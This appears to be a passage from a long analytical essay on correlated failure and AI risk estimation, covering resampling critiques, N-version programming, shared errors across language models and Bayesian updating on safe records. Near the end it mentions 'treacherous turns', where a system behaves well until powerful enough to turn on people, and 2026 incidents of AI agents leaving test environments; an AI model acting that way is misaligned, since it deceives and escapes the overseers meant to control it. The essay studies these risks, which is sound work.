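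*Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) gives a toy model in which uncertainty about a shared probability raises the chance that a galaxy has no intelligent life by more than 42 orders of magnitude. The paradox is that a galaxy with so many stars ought to contain other civilisations, yet we see none. The model has 100 billion stars, and the probability that intelligent life arises at any one of them is the product of nine factors. If every factor is exactly 0.1, the product is one in a billion, so the galaxy has 100 inhabited stars on average and the probability that it has none is 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴. If each factor is instead equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 0.2, the galaxy is empty 21.45% of the time in the paper's simulation.

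In both versions, the probability of life at any one star is one in a billion, because the factors vary independently and each still has a mean of 0.1. The average number of inhabited stars is therefore still 100. But all the stars share the nine factors, so if several factors happen to be low, the entire galaxy is probably empty.

Sandberg and colleagues then repeatedly picked one published estimate at random for each of the real factors and multiplied the picks together. The median result was 100 detectable civilisations in the galaxy and the mean was 53 million. But 30% of the results were below one, so an empty galaxy should not surprise us much.

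### The essay "Dissolving AI Risk"

*‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, a 2022 essay by Alex Bates, applied the same resampling method to the risk that out-of-control AI permanently disempowers humanity. Bates wrote it for a contest held by the Future Fund, a grantmaker. The fund estimated the risk at 15% and gave 3% as an example of an estimate that would greatly change its plans.

The essay breaks the catastrophe into six steps, all of which have to happen. It adapts them from a 2021 report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. Bates asked readers of online AI-risk forums to estimate the probability of each step given the ones before it. Of the 42 people who answered, 14 described themselves as at least marginally expert. In the table, AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which means AI with broadly human-level abilities or better.

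| Step, given the steps before it | Average answer |
| --- | --- |
| There are strong incentives to build and use AGI | 97.2% |
| Aligned systems are at first much harder to build than misaligned ones that look attractive | 72.8% |
| Nobody deliberately gives AGI a catastrophic task | 62.5% |
| AGI receives inputs that give it the power to do great damage | 85.1% |
| This grows until AGI permanently disempowers roughly all of humanity | 57.0% |
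| The result is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% |

The product of these averages is 18.7%, close to the average answer of 23.2% when Bates asked respondents about the catastrophe directly. Bates then picked one person's answer at random for each step, multiplied the six together, and repeated this 5,000 times. About half of the products were below 3%, and about 5% of them were 50% or higher. The headline estimate was 1.6%.

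Bates says the drop occurs because high and low answers don't cancel when we multiply probabilities. If one step has a probability of 10%, the product can't exceed 10%, even if all the other steps are certain. That is correct, and it makes the distribution of products very lopsided, with many low values and a few high ones. Bates concludes that we more likely than not live in a world where the risk is below 3%.

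In 2023 the grantmaker Open Philanthropy awarded the essay a $25,000 third prize in another contest, which had 135 entries. Schukraft notes in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* that the judges did not endorse every argument in the winning entries.

### Which average gives the probability of one event

The 1.6% comes from a geometric mean of odds. To calculate it, we convert each of the n probabilities q into odds q/(1 − q), multiply the odds together, take the nth root, and convert the result back to a probability. For two experts who say 1% and 10%, this gives 3.2%, while the arithmetic mean is 5.5%. *Average probabilities, not log odds* discusses this pair of experts and favours 5.5%.

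Readers of Bates's essay objected that the arithmetic mean is the right average here. The essay treats the 5,000 products as possible worlds, each with its own risk. The catastrophe is a single event, so its probability is the average risk over those worlds, just as the probability that one developer fails is the mean of θ. By the essay's own figures, 1.6% is too low. If 5% of the worlds have a risk of at least 50%, they alone contribute at least 2.5% to the total probability.

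One commenter tested the two averages with a bet. You win if two coins both land heads. One coin is fair, and the other has either a 2% or a 98% probability of heads, but you don't know which. Your chance of winning is either 1% or 49%, and if both are equally likely, it is 25% overall. A bet that pays $80 if you win and costs $20 if you lose is then worth $5 on average. The geometric mean of odds gives 9%, so you would turn the bet down if you used it.

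The arithmetic mean of the 5,000 products was 9.65%. Another commenter pointed out that we can find this mean without a simulation. If we draw the answers to different steps independently, the average of the products equals the product of the six averages. The author calculated that product from the arithmetic means and got 9.74%. The small difference comes from missing survey answers and random sampling. So if we use arithmetic means throughout, accounting for the spread in the answers doesn't change the estimate. The 18.7% was higher because the averages in the survey table are geometric means of odds, which give a larger product for these answers.

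The comparison with the Fermi paradox therefore fails in the most important respect. The galaxy is empty only if 100 billion trials all have the same outcome, and the probability of that depends heavily on the spread. The survey was about one catastrophe, and changing the spread doesn't make a single event less likely if the mean stays the same.

In reply, the author defended the geometric mean of odds as a sensible default for combining forecasts, but granted that there was a reasonable case for the arithmetic mean. Two large comparisons of forecasts provide some evidence for that default, since the geometric mean beat both the average probability and the median. But those comparisons tested ways to combine several people's considered opinions on one question. They don't show how to average over possible worlds, and most of the 5,000 opinions that the simulation produced weren't the opinion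 of any respondent. The geometric mean is also very sensitive to a few low answers. When the author dropped the highest and lowest 10% of answers to each question, the geometric mean rose from 1.6% to about 7%.

The author's main reply was that giving any single figure misses the point, because a low-risk world and a high-risk world call for different strategies. For example, someone buys a house in an area where some houses have bad wiring, so theirs has a 10% risk of fire each year. A builder then tells them that the risk is 50% a year if an electrician called Smith did the wiring, and 1% if not. The buyer should find out who did it before deciding whether to insure the house or sell it.

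This defence works because the house faces the risk again every year. The first-year risk is 10% either way. For the risk to average 10%, Smith must have wired about 18% of the houses. The probability of at least one fire over five years is then 22%, compared with 41% if each year had an independent 10% risk. Knowing who did the wiring also helps because you can still act on it. The same would be true of AI risk if people could learn which kind of world they are in early enough to change course. The essay's advice to spend more on finding out doesn't depend on the 1.6% figure.

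### Errors that run through every step

Resampling also combines one person's answer to the first step with other people's answers to the rest. This assumes that if someone is too pessimistic about one step, we learn nothing about their other answers. In a commenter's example, one forecaster gives each of the six steps a probability of 10% and another gives each step 99%. Their overall estimates are one in a million and 94%. If we think one of them is right but have no idea which, the probability of catastrophe is about 47%. If we instead draw each step's answer at random from the two forecasters, the average probability is 0.545⁶, or 2.6%.

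The example of the five developers shows why the gap is so large. A shared unknown makes it much more likely that every trial fails, and the catastrophe corresponds to that case because it requires all six steps. If one fact, such as how hard alignment is, raises the probability of several steps at once, treating errors in the steps as independent will underestimate the risk.

The author called this the strongest objection to the method and the essay's biggest limitation, but thought the conclusion still held. The survey answers were more correlated than chance would explain, though the correlations mostly involved the step about how hard alignment is. Merging the six steps into four, which removes some of the possible correlations, gave a broadly similar distribution. When the author multiplied each respondent's own six answers together instead of mixing different people's answers, the geometric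 mean rose from 1.6% to 2.3%, which the author considered tolerable given that the uncertainty spans orders of magnitude.

The arithmetic mean rose much more, from about 9.6% to 17.3%. This is the relevant comparison for the probability of a single catastrophe, and it puts the estimate back near the 18.7% that the essay set out to correct. The 17.3% is not reliable either, because it comes from 42 people who chose to answer an online survey, and some of the correlation may reflect their general optimism or pessimism rather than how the steps are connected in the world. But the essay's evidence gives no reason to think that uncertainty makes the risk ten times smaller.

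We also can't learn from the survey how wide the distribution of θ should be. Each respondent gave a single probability for each step, which is the mean of whatever distribution they had in mind. Bates chose not to let them describe a distribution, and some complained that one number couldn't express their view. How much respondents disagree with each other is different from how uncertain each of them is.

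Suppose two people both give each of five developers a 50% probability of failure. The first thinks the failures are independent. The second thinks alignment is equally likely to be easy, with a 1% failure rate, or very hard, with a 99% failure rate. A survey of these individual probabilities would record the same answer for both people, but the probability that all five developers succeed is 3% for the first and 48% for the second.

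## Evidence that separately built systems fail together

Nobody can directly observe how strongly the failures of different AI developers depend on one another. Software engineers have studied a similar question since the 1970s, when some proposed making critical programs safer by having several teams write the same program separately. A computer runs all the versions and uses the majority output. If each of three versions fails on one input in 1,000 and the failures are independent, the majority fails on only about three inputs in a million.

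### Twenty-seven versions of one program

In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program from the same specification, without communicating. The program had to decide from radar readings whether to launch an interceptor missile. Every version passed 200 preliminary tests. Knight and Leveson then ran every version on a million random inputs and compared the answers with a reference program's.

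The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) reports that voting still helped. Averaged over every possible group of three versions, the majority vote was about ten times as reliable as a single version. But some groups of three were considerably less reliable than some single versions, so an engineer can't infer from the average how safe a particular system is.

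Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in place of the students. They gave the original specification to 23 models and asked each for a version in each of three programming languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the preliminary tests. On the million random inputs, 27 of these versions made no mistakes, while the worst failed 10,469 times. Two or more versions failed together on 429 inputs, compared with 115 expected under independence. Most of those 115 come from the worst version, whose failures would often coincide with another version's by chance. The 13 Pascal versions don't include it, and they had 419 joint failures, compared with about three expected under independence.

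The agents' joint failures came mostly from one geometric check. The program has to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius, and many versions calculated the circle that passes through all three points. If the points form a long, flat triangle, a smaller circle contains them, so these versions gave the wrong answer.

Majority voting among three versions reduced the average number of failures from 387 for a single version to 131. The worst version alone contributes more than half of the 387, and without it the single-version average would be about 173. Much of the benefit therefore came from protection against one bad program, and voting helped much less with the mistakes that many versions shared.

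### Why hard inputs are enough

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already shown why separate teams should not expect independent failures. They imagine the population of all the programs that teams might write for a given specification. For each input x, let θ(x) be the proportion of these programs that fail on it. If we pick two programs at random, the first choice has no effect on the second, so both fail on a particular input x with probability θ(x)². We don't know which input will come next, so we average over the inputs:

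P(both fail) = E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ).

Independence would give only the first term, E[θ]². The second term is the covariance of the two failures. It arises as in de Finetti's theorem, except that the shared unknown is now the input. One version's failure is evidence that the input is hard, which makes the other version's failure more likely. The failures are independent only if every input that can occur is equally hard.

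Littlewood and colleagues illustrate this with an invented program that has only five possible inputs.

| Input | How often it occurs | Proportion of possible versions that fail on it (θ) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 99% | 0 |
| 2 | 0.1% | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.4% | 0.6 |
| 4 | 0.45% | 0.7 |
| 5 | 0.05% | 0.3 |

A randomly chosen version fails 0.58% of the time. If versions failed independently, two would fail together 0.0034% of the time, but the probability that both fail is the average of θ², which is 0.37%, about 110 times as high. Once one version has failed, the other fails with probability 0.37/0.58, or 64%.

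Two versions are still better than one if either can prevent the accident by itself, as when each can shut down a reactor. But a majority vote among three versions does slightly worse than a single version in this example. The majority is wrong on an input with probability 3θ² − 2θ³, which averages 0.63%, compared with 0.58% for a single version. Most teams get inputs 3 and 4 wrong, so voting makes a wrong answer on them more likely. With a very large number of versions, the majority would be wrong on both inputs every time, and the failure probability would rise to 0.85%.

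Separately built systems can fail together even if the teams don't talk to each other, attend the same courses or use the same tools. Eckhardt and Lee assume the teams are as separate as possible, and the systems' failures still depend on one another because every team is working on the same problem.

### What different methods can do

In 1989 Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended the model to teams that use different methods. Method A now has its own difficulty θ_A(x) for each input, and method B has θ_B(x). One program from each method will both fail with probability

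E[θ_A θ_B] = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

A covariance can be negative, so joint failures can be rarer than under independence. Suppose half the inputs are of one kind and half of another. Programs written with method A fail on 2% of the first kind and never on the second, while programs written with method B fail on 2% of the second kind and never on the first. Each program then fails 1% of the time overall. Two A programs fail together 0.02% of the time, twice the rate expected if their failures were independent. An A program and a B program never fail together.

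Even when the covariance is positive, a pair that mixes methods A and B fails together no more often than the average of an A pair and a B pair, because θ_A θ_B is never larger than the average of θ_A² and θ_B². However, if B is a much worse method, the mixed pair can still fail together more often than two A programs. Littlewood and Miller calculated a positive covariance for Knight and Leveson's programs and a negative one for an experiment with deliberately planted errors, which Littlewood and colleagues call a rather contrived case.

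Aircraft makers have disagreed about whether the separation is worthwhile. Airbus used deliberately different versions of the flight-control software in its A320. Boeing decided against this for the 777 because it would have restricted communication between software and system engineers, and that communication helps catch mistakes in the requirements.

### Language models with the same wrong answers

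Multiple-choice tests can show whether AI models share mistakes, because two models that are both wrong may still choose different wrong options. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined over 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On a public leaderboard called Helm, 71 models answered 14,042 questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On a second leaderboard, run by the company Hugging Face, 349 models answered 12,032 questions, most of which had ten options. There the agreement was 42%, compared with 13% for random choices.

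Pairs of models from the same company or with the same underlying architecture agreed more often. More accurate models also agreed more often, even after the researchers allowed for both factors. A model from Google and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong option 99.9% of the time, although the researchers knew of no published connection between them.

These percentages don't measure how often two models fail together, because they leave out every question that only one of the two got wrong. The baseline is also low, because some wrong options are more plausible than others. Even models with nothing in common except the question would therefore agree more often than random guessers.

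Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each employer ranks the applicants with a randomly chosen language model and interviews the top quarter. If 20 employers' rankings were unrelated, 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%, of applicants would get no interviews. In the simulation, where the rankings were correlated, about 20% got none. Not all of this is due to shared error, since some applicants are less suitable than others, and several employers will have picked the same model by chance.

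A further question is whether better models make more varied mistakes. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, compared 130 models on two sets of multiple-choice questions. Accurate models agree a great deal simply because they are usually right. For example, two independent models with 90% accuracy are both right on 81% of questions. The study therefore measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

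κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

The expected agreement is what two independent models of the same accuracy would reach, so κ is 0 for independent models and positive if their mistakes overlap more than independent models' mistakes would. The researchers divided the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with other developers' models in the same group. On both sets of questions, κ rose with accuracy. κ was nearly the same for easy and hard questions, so the trend isn't just because better models have only hard questions left to get wrong.

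The models in these two studies are now old. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 more recent models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 models failed on the same 17 problems, or 5.2%. If their errors were independent, we would expect practically none, since even models that were each wrong half the time would all fail on fewer than one in 10²⁰ problems. A statistical model fitted to the correlation between every pair of models predicted only 2.3%.

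Chen explains the excess with a simple mixture. With probability π a problem defeats every model, and otherwise each model fails independently with probability α. The probability that all m models fail is then

π + (1 − π)αᵐ.

In de Finetti's terms, the mixing distribution puts weight π on θ = 1 and the rest on θ = α. As we add models, the second term shrinks towards zero, so the risk approaches π but never falls below it. As with the five developers, the correlation between pairs isn't enough to determine this figure.

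Seventeen problems are not many, and the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from 3.0% to 8.1%. A wrong entry in the answer key would also look like a failure of every model. But another of Chen's experiments suggests that multiple-choice tests hide some shared failures. When 79 science questions came with answer options, at least one model got each question right. When Chen removed the options and asked the models to write their own answers, every model failed on the same 10 questions. When many models choose from a list of options, at least one is likely to pick the right answer by luck.

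### What a second model adds

Correlated errors matter most when people use several models to check or outvote one another. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the models that were wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, so the right answer often lost the vote.

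*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) measures how much correlated failures reduce the benefit of voting. Twelve models wrote programs for 224 contest problems in five programming languages, with three styles of prompt. The researchers discarded programs that failed three basic tests and simulated votes among the rest. A single program was completely correct 88% of the time, a vote of three 90% and a vote of five 91%. Votes of three achieved 0.43 of the gain that the same programs would have achieved if their failures were independent, and votes of five achieved 0.44. When all the programs came from one model, these fractions fell to 0.27 and 0.24. Mixing programming languages helped a little, and mixing prompts hardly helped at all.

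The best two-model vote was correct 97% of the time, but the stronger of the two models reached 98% by itself.

The calculation for independent failures assumes that all the tests for a problem are equally hard. Differences in difficulty alone make programs fail together, so the missing 56% or 57% of the gain need not come from anything the models have in common. The researchers partly addressed this by analysing extreme and ordinary inputs separately, and failures coincided more often than chance predicts on both. They also read roughly 650 faulty programs. For one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, yet most had the same underlying fault. Counting failures on the same tests can therefore also underestimate how much the programs share.

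A common recommendation is to have a model checked by one from a different family. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, examined this with 15 open models that judged whether statements were true, reading the models' verdicts from their internal activity. The correlation between two models' errors was 0.36 within a family and 0.26 across families, but the proportion of false statements that both models accepted barely changed. If two models make errors with probabilities p₁ and p₂ and correlation ρ, they are both wrong with probability

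p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

If two models are each wrong 20% of the time, reducing the correlation between their errors, ρ, from 0.36 to 0.26 lowers the probability that both are wrong from 9.8% to 8.2%. Keeping ρ at 0.36 and reducing both error rates to 15% lowers it to 6.8%. A checker from another model family is therefore a poor choice if it is noticeably less accurate.

### Safety techniques and two incidents

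AI developers usually combine several safety techniques, hoping that one will work where another fails. A weakness common to all of them would defeat that purpose. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) reviews a sample of alignment techniques and considers which failure modes they share. It recommends that researchers prioritize techniques whose failures are unlikely to coincide with those of the leading ones. The analysis is theoretical and exploratory. It identifies weaknesses that techniques might share, but has no data on how often they fail together.

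Goel and colleagues mention two safeguards that were less different than they seemed. Refusal training teaches a model to decline dangerous requests, while unlearning is supposed to remove the dangerous knowledge itself. Researchers had proposed unlearning as an additional layer of protection, but later work found that it functions much like refusal training. Multiplying the two failure probabilities would therefore have understated the chance that both safeguards fail.

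In 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents had left their test environments. These incidents are good evidence that the two companies share an unsolved problem only if each incident was unlikely to begin with. If each company had a 10% risk, both would have such an incident with probability 1% under independence and 10% if one fact decided both outcomes, so the two incidents would favour a common cause by 10 to 1. If each had a 90% risk, the probabilities would be 81% and 90%, and the incidents would be almost no evidence of a common cause. Nobody knows which of these is closer to the truth. The evidence is also selective, because we hear only about companies that had an incident, noticed it and disclosed it.

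### A hard problem, the same data or the same methods

Systems can fail together because the problem is hard, because they learned from the same data, or because their developers used the same methods. The cause matters, since developers can change their data and methods but not how hard the problem is.

Knight and Leveson's experiment is the best evidence that difficulty causes joint failures. The students worked separately, and although they had taken similar courses, they had not all learned from one enormous collection of text. According to Ron and colleagues, later research traced most of their programs' joint failures to a small number of faults, particularly in geometric calculations. Coding agents also had trouble with geometry, which suggests this part of the program is hard for anyone. But AI models learn from text and code that people wrote, so the agents may have picked up human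 mistakes. The new experiment can't separate the two explanations.

Goel and colleagues offer some evidence on methods. Many developers give their models instruction tuning, additional training to follow users' requests, and κ rose more steeply with accuracy in models that had received it. Between Falcon3 and Llama 3.1, which come from different developers, κ rose from 0.04 to 0.17 after instruction tuning. A version of Falcon3 with a different architecture had lower values, but instruction tuning raised those as well, from 0.02 to 0.07. The researchers suspect that developers use similar sets of instructions, in which case the shared method is partly shared data.

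All three causes would make it more likely that all five developers fail, but they differ in what a sixth developer could do about them. If the first five failed because of a common dataset or technique, a sixth could succeed by using a different one. If they failed because alignment is very hard, a change of technique would help only if the new one tends to fail in different cases, as in Littlewood and Miller's model. AI agents could also pick up bad behaviour from one another, but that is direct influence, not a common cause.

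### A million inputs but only one alignment problem

Knight and Leveson could measure how much difficulty varies because they had a million inputs. Each input was a new draw of θ, and they could infer the spread of the draws from the number of joint failures. If they had run their 27 programs on a single input and nine had failed, they could have estimated θ for that input at about one third, but not how much θ varies from one input to another.

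AI developers are in this second position, because they all face the same unknown, the difficulty of alignment. When we say their failure rate might be 1% or 99%, we are describing our uncertainty about that difficulty, and we have no series of other alignment problems to check it against. We also can't apply the correlations of 0.26 or 0.36 from the language model experiments to the five developers, because those numbers measure how errors coincide on a particular set of test questions, and they change with the questions and even with the answer format. The experiments do give us a reason to distrust the 41% figure for at least one failure among the five, because it assumes an independence that separate teams have repeatedly failed to achieve, but we can't work out from them how far below 41% the right figure is. More developers wouldn't solve this, because a hundred of them would be like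 a hundred programs tested on the same input.

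## What safe attempts and safe years show

A hundred developers who all face the same alignment problem can't tell us how hard other alignment problems would be, but their results are evidence about this one. If the first few succeed, low values of θ become more probable and high values less so. For anyone who knows θ, a run of n safe trials has probability (1 − θ)ⁿ. After seeing such a run, we therefore multiply the weight that μ gives to each θ by (1 − θ)ⁿ and rescale the weights to sum to 1. The probability that the next trial fails is the average of θ under the new weights:

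P(next fails | n safe) = ∫₀¹ θ(1 − θ)ⁿ dμ(θ) / ∫₀¹ (1 − θ)ⁿ dμ(θ).

For a Beta distribution we don't need to work out the integrals, because multiplying its density by (1 − θ)ⁿ only adds n to the exponent of 1 − θ. So Beta(a, b) turns into Beta(a, b + n), and the probability that the next trial fails is the new mean:

a/(a + b + n).

If s of the n trials fail, the numerator becomes a + s. The prior has the same effect as a record of a + b earlier trials, a of which failed. It takes a + b safe trials to halve the initial estimate. That is ten trials under Beta(1, 9) but only one under Beta(0.1, 0.9).

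The table shows the rule's results for the four mixing distributions from the five-developer example. The next trial could be a sixth developer if we judge it exchangeable with the first five. If the developers differ, we need a hierarchical model.

| Mixing distribution for θ | Risk at the start | After one safe trial | After five safe trials | After 20 safe trials | After one failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
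| Certainly 0.1 (independent trials) | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Beta(1, 9) | 10% | 9.1% | 6.7% | 3.3% | 18% |
| Beta(0.1, 0.9) | 10% | 5% | 1.7% | 0.5% | 55% |
| 0 or 1 (all-or-nothing) | 10% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The correlation ρ between trials determines how much the first result changes the estimated risk, whatever the shape of μ. One safe trial lowers the estimate from p to p(1 − ρ), and one failure raises it to p + (1 − p)ρ. Both changes grow with ρ, so anyone who would find one success very reassuring must also find one failure very alarming. Weighted by their probabilities, the two changes cancel. Under Beta(0.1, 0.9), for example, the estimate has a 90% chance of falling by 5 percentage points and a 10% chance of rising by 45.

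### Laplace's rule and the chance that nothing ever fails

In the oldest case of this rule, from 1774, Pierre-Simon Laplace treated every value of θ as equally likely, which is Beta(1, 1). After n safe trials, the next one then fails with probability 1/(n + 2). After five safe trials, this gives 14%, which is higher than the 10% we began with for the developers because Laplace starts from a 50% risk.

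*J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau, 2023) discusses an awkward consequence of Laplace's rule. After n safe trials, the probability that the next m are all safe is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). This shrinks to zero as m grows, so under the rule a failure is certain to come eventually, however long the safe record. The Victorian mathematician Augustus De Morgan pointed out that after 100 favourable cases, the odds are 1,000 to 101 against the next thousand all being favourable, and thought this "at variance with all our notions". Every Beta distribution has the same property, because none puts any weight on θ being exactly zero.

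In 1932 the biologist J. B. S. Haldane proposed giving "no exceptions ever" a probability of its own. Let u be that probability, and suppose that θ is otherwise spread evenly from 0 to 1. After n safe trials, the probability that the next one fails is

(1 − u)/((n + 2)(nu + 1)).

Wagenmakers and colleagues note that Haldane's printed formula has 1 in place of 1 − u, presumably a misprint, since the printed version gives exceptions a positive probability even if u is 1. With u = ½, the corrected formula simplifies to 1/(n + 2)², so the risk falls roughly with the square of the number of safe trials. After ten safe trials, the probability that the next 11 are also safe is 96%, compared with 50% under Laplace's rule.

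If we apply Haldane's idea to the developers with u = 0.8, the risk for the first trial is again 10%. After five safe trials, the risk for the sixth is 0.6%, and the probability that no developer will ever fail has risen from 80% to 96%. This is more optimistic than every row of the table except the last, mostly because we started with a probability of 80% that θ = 0. Giving weight to θ = 0 makes sense if some fact could rule out failure altogether. But if the safety technique only works very well, θ is small and positive, and we can't tell from a few safe trials whether it is one in a thousand or one in a million.

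### SketchyBot

SketchyBot is an imaginary AI system from an online discussion of extinction risk. Running it for one month has a 5% chance of destroying the world. The writer who invented it used to calculate such risks over five years as 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%, but then realised that this treats the 60 months as independent. If SketchyBot is either completely safe or certain to destroy the world on its first day, and we don't know which, then running it for five years is no riskier than running it for one day.

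| Model, each with a 5% risk in the first month | Risk over one year | Risk over five years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Independent months | 46% | 95% |
| Beta(0.05, 0.95) | 15% | 21% |
| All-or-nothing | 5% | 5% |

Any mixture of independent trials with a 5% risk in the first month gives a five-year risk between 5% and 95%. Under Beta(0.05, 0.95), more than two thirds of the five-year risk comes in the first year. If the world survives the first month, the risk for the second is 2.5%, and if it survives to the last month, the risk for that month is below 0.1%. The same figures apply to 60 copies running side by side for a month, if we judge the copies exchangeable.

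SketchyBot's inventor first explained the difference in terms of epistemic and aleatory uncertainty, suggesting that a risk compounds only to the extent that it reflects chance in the world rather than our ignorance. Other participants found counterexamples in both directions. If a truly random training process gives the system bad values 5% of the time, the uncertainty is pure chance, but it is settled once training ends, so the risk stays at 5% however long the system runs and however many copies there are.

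Conversely, a risk can compound even when the system is deterministic. Suppose the system gives a disastrous answer to 1% of all possible questions, we don't know which ones, and the questions we ask are unrelated. The chance of at least one disastrous answer then compounds with every question and reaches 63% after 100. Whether a risk compounds depends on whether the outcome of one month or question would change our estimate for the next.

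### A century without nuclear war

People often extrapolate forecasts of nuclear war the way SketchyBot's inventor did. If experts put the risk at 1% a year, treating the years as independent gives a 63% chance of war within a century. A blogger who objected to this compared independent years with an exchangeable model, using a deliberately high annual risk of 5%. The chance of a century without nuclear war was 0.6% with independent years and 17% with the exchangeable model. A Beta(1, 19) prior roughly reproduces the 17%, giving 19/119, or 16%. With that prior, the annual risk falls to 1/60 after 40 peaceful years, whereas it stays at 5% if the years are independent.

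With inputs the blogger considered more realistic, the probability of war within the century was 76% under independence and 57% under the exchangeable model. Allowing for what we would learn therefore lowers the probability, but war remains more likely than not.

The answer also depends on the prior, and a record without failures gives little evidence about which prior is right. Suppose there have been 80 years without a nuclear war. Laplace's rule gives an annual risk of 1.2%. Jeffreys' prior, Beta(½, ½), another common choice when little is known, gives 0.6%, and Beta(0.1, 0.9) gives 0.1%. Once n is much larger than a + b, the estimate is roughly a/n, so a hundred more peaceful years would lower all three figures but leave the highest about ten times the lowest. In a discussion of nuclear forecasts, two participants signing as Peter and Josh objected that the history of nuclear war is too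 limited to validate any particular model of the risk. They wanted to see how such models perform on the rare events most similar to nuclear war. Data on those events could help us estimate a.

We also have to decide what counts as a trial. The philosopher Nick Bostrom compares inventing technologies to drawing balls from an urn, where a black ball is a technology that devastates civilisation. So far nobody has drawn one. If n draws have been safe and m more follow in the next century, Laplace's rule gives a probability of m/(n + m + 1) that at least one of those m is black. The table shows an online calculation with four measures of the number of draws.

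| What counts as a draw | Chance of a black ball in the next century |
| --- | --- |
| A year since the beginning of agriculture | 1% |
| A year since about 1770 | 28% |
| A year of one person's life since 1750 | 62% |
| A fixed amount of economic output since 1750 | 90% |

Counting months instead of years multiplies n and m by 12 and leaves the second figure almost unchanged, so the size of the unit hardly matters. The ratio of future to past activity matters much more. If danger comes from economic output, and the next century will produce nearly ten times as much as the whole period since 1750, our safe record is short compared with what is coming. AI companies also have to choose what to count, since they could measure a safe record in years, training runs, users or conversations. When activity is growing fast, counting in years makes the safe record look longer than it is relative to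 the activity ahead.

### Risk that falls because we learn

Under any mixture, the estimated risk never rises as safe trials accumulate. It can fall even if θ is constant within each possible world, because each safe trial makes the dangerous worlds less probable. The danger itself might also fall, for example because people build better defences. The two explanations can produce the same sequence of annual estimates, but they imply very different values for prevention.

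Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, examines whether preventing human extinction is overwhelmingly valuable. His starting point is a model by Toby Ord and Thomas Adamczewski in which humanity faces the same risk r in every century. The expected number of future centuries is then

(1 − r) + (1 − r)² + (1 − r)³ + … = (1 − r)/r,

which is four if r is 20% and 999 if r is 0.1%. Reducing this century's risk by a fraction f adds f centuries on average, whatever r is. If r is high, the reduction is large but humanity would probably die out soon afterwards anyway. If r is low, survival is worth more but the reduction is tiny.

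Now suppose that r is constant but unknown, and equally likely to be 0.1% or 39.9%. The risk for this century is still 20%, but the expected number of centuries is the average of 999 and 1.5, or about 500. After five safe centuries the estimated risk falls to 3%, although the actual risk in each possible world is unchanged. Halving this century's risk still adds only half a century on average, because it adds half a century in each world.

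Thorstad contrasts constant risk with the "time of perils" hypothesis that humanity faces high risk for a few centuries and low risk after that. If the risk is 20% for this century and the next and 0.1% per century from then on, humanity's expected survival is 641 centuries. Halving this century's risk then adds 80 centuries, 160 times as many as when the risk is constant but unknown. Falling risk estimates alone don't show which case holds. The time of perils hypothesis requires a reason why the danger falls, and Thorstad argues that the hypothesis is probably false.

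### Hard worlds that look safe

In the all-or-nothing model, one success proves that alignment is easy. This is because the model assumes that every trial fails in a hard world. If failure shows up in only one trial in ten there, a safe trial is weak evidence. Suppose we have a 10% credence that the world is hard in this sense, and that an easy world has no failures at all. After five safe trials, the credence in a hard world is

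0.1 × 0.9⁵ / (0.1 × 0.9⁵ + 0.9) = 6.2%.

It takes 23 safe trials to bring it down to 1%.

Tests are even less informative if they can't reveal the failure that worries us. SketchyBot's inventor warned that a safe record might be weak evidence about advanced AI because of "treacherous turns", in which a system behaves well while it is weak and turns on people once it is powerful enough to succeed. Other failures may appear only at higher capability without any deception, such as mistakes that are dangerous only when a system controls important infrastructure. Below that level of capability, a hard world produces the same safe trials as an easy one, so the 10% credence stays at 10% however many safe trials there are. Similarly, a patient who has taken a small dose of a drug every day for a year has good evidence about tomorrow's small dose, but little about a dose a hundred times larger. The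 formula a/(a + b + n) doesn't apply here, because growth in capability breaks the symmetry between early and late trials.

We may also be unsure which kind of hard world to worry about. If we divide the 10% equally between a world where one trial in ten fails from the beginning and a world where failures appear only later, each starts at 5%. Five safe trials lower the credence in the first to 3.0% and raise the credence in the second slightly, to 5.1%. The total falls to 8.1%, and no number of early safe trials can bring it below 5.3%. As safe trials accumulate, a growing share of the remaining risk comes from failures that the tests could not have detected.

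Counting only catastrophes also discards information. Suppose a trial in a hard world ends in catastrophe 10% of the time and in a near miss 50% of the time, while in an easy world near misses happen 5% of the time and catastrophes never. If we start with 10% credence that the world is hard, a trial with no incident lowers it to 4.5%, but a near miss raises it to 53%. Both trials would count as safe if we recorded only catastrophes. The escapes from test environments that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in 2026 are failures if the question is whether developers can contain their systems, but near misses at most if the question is whether AI will permanently disempower humanity.

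### Only survivors can count safe years

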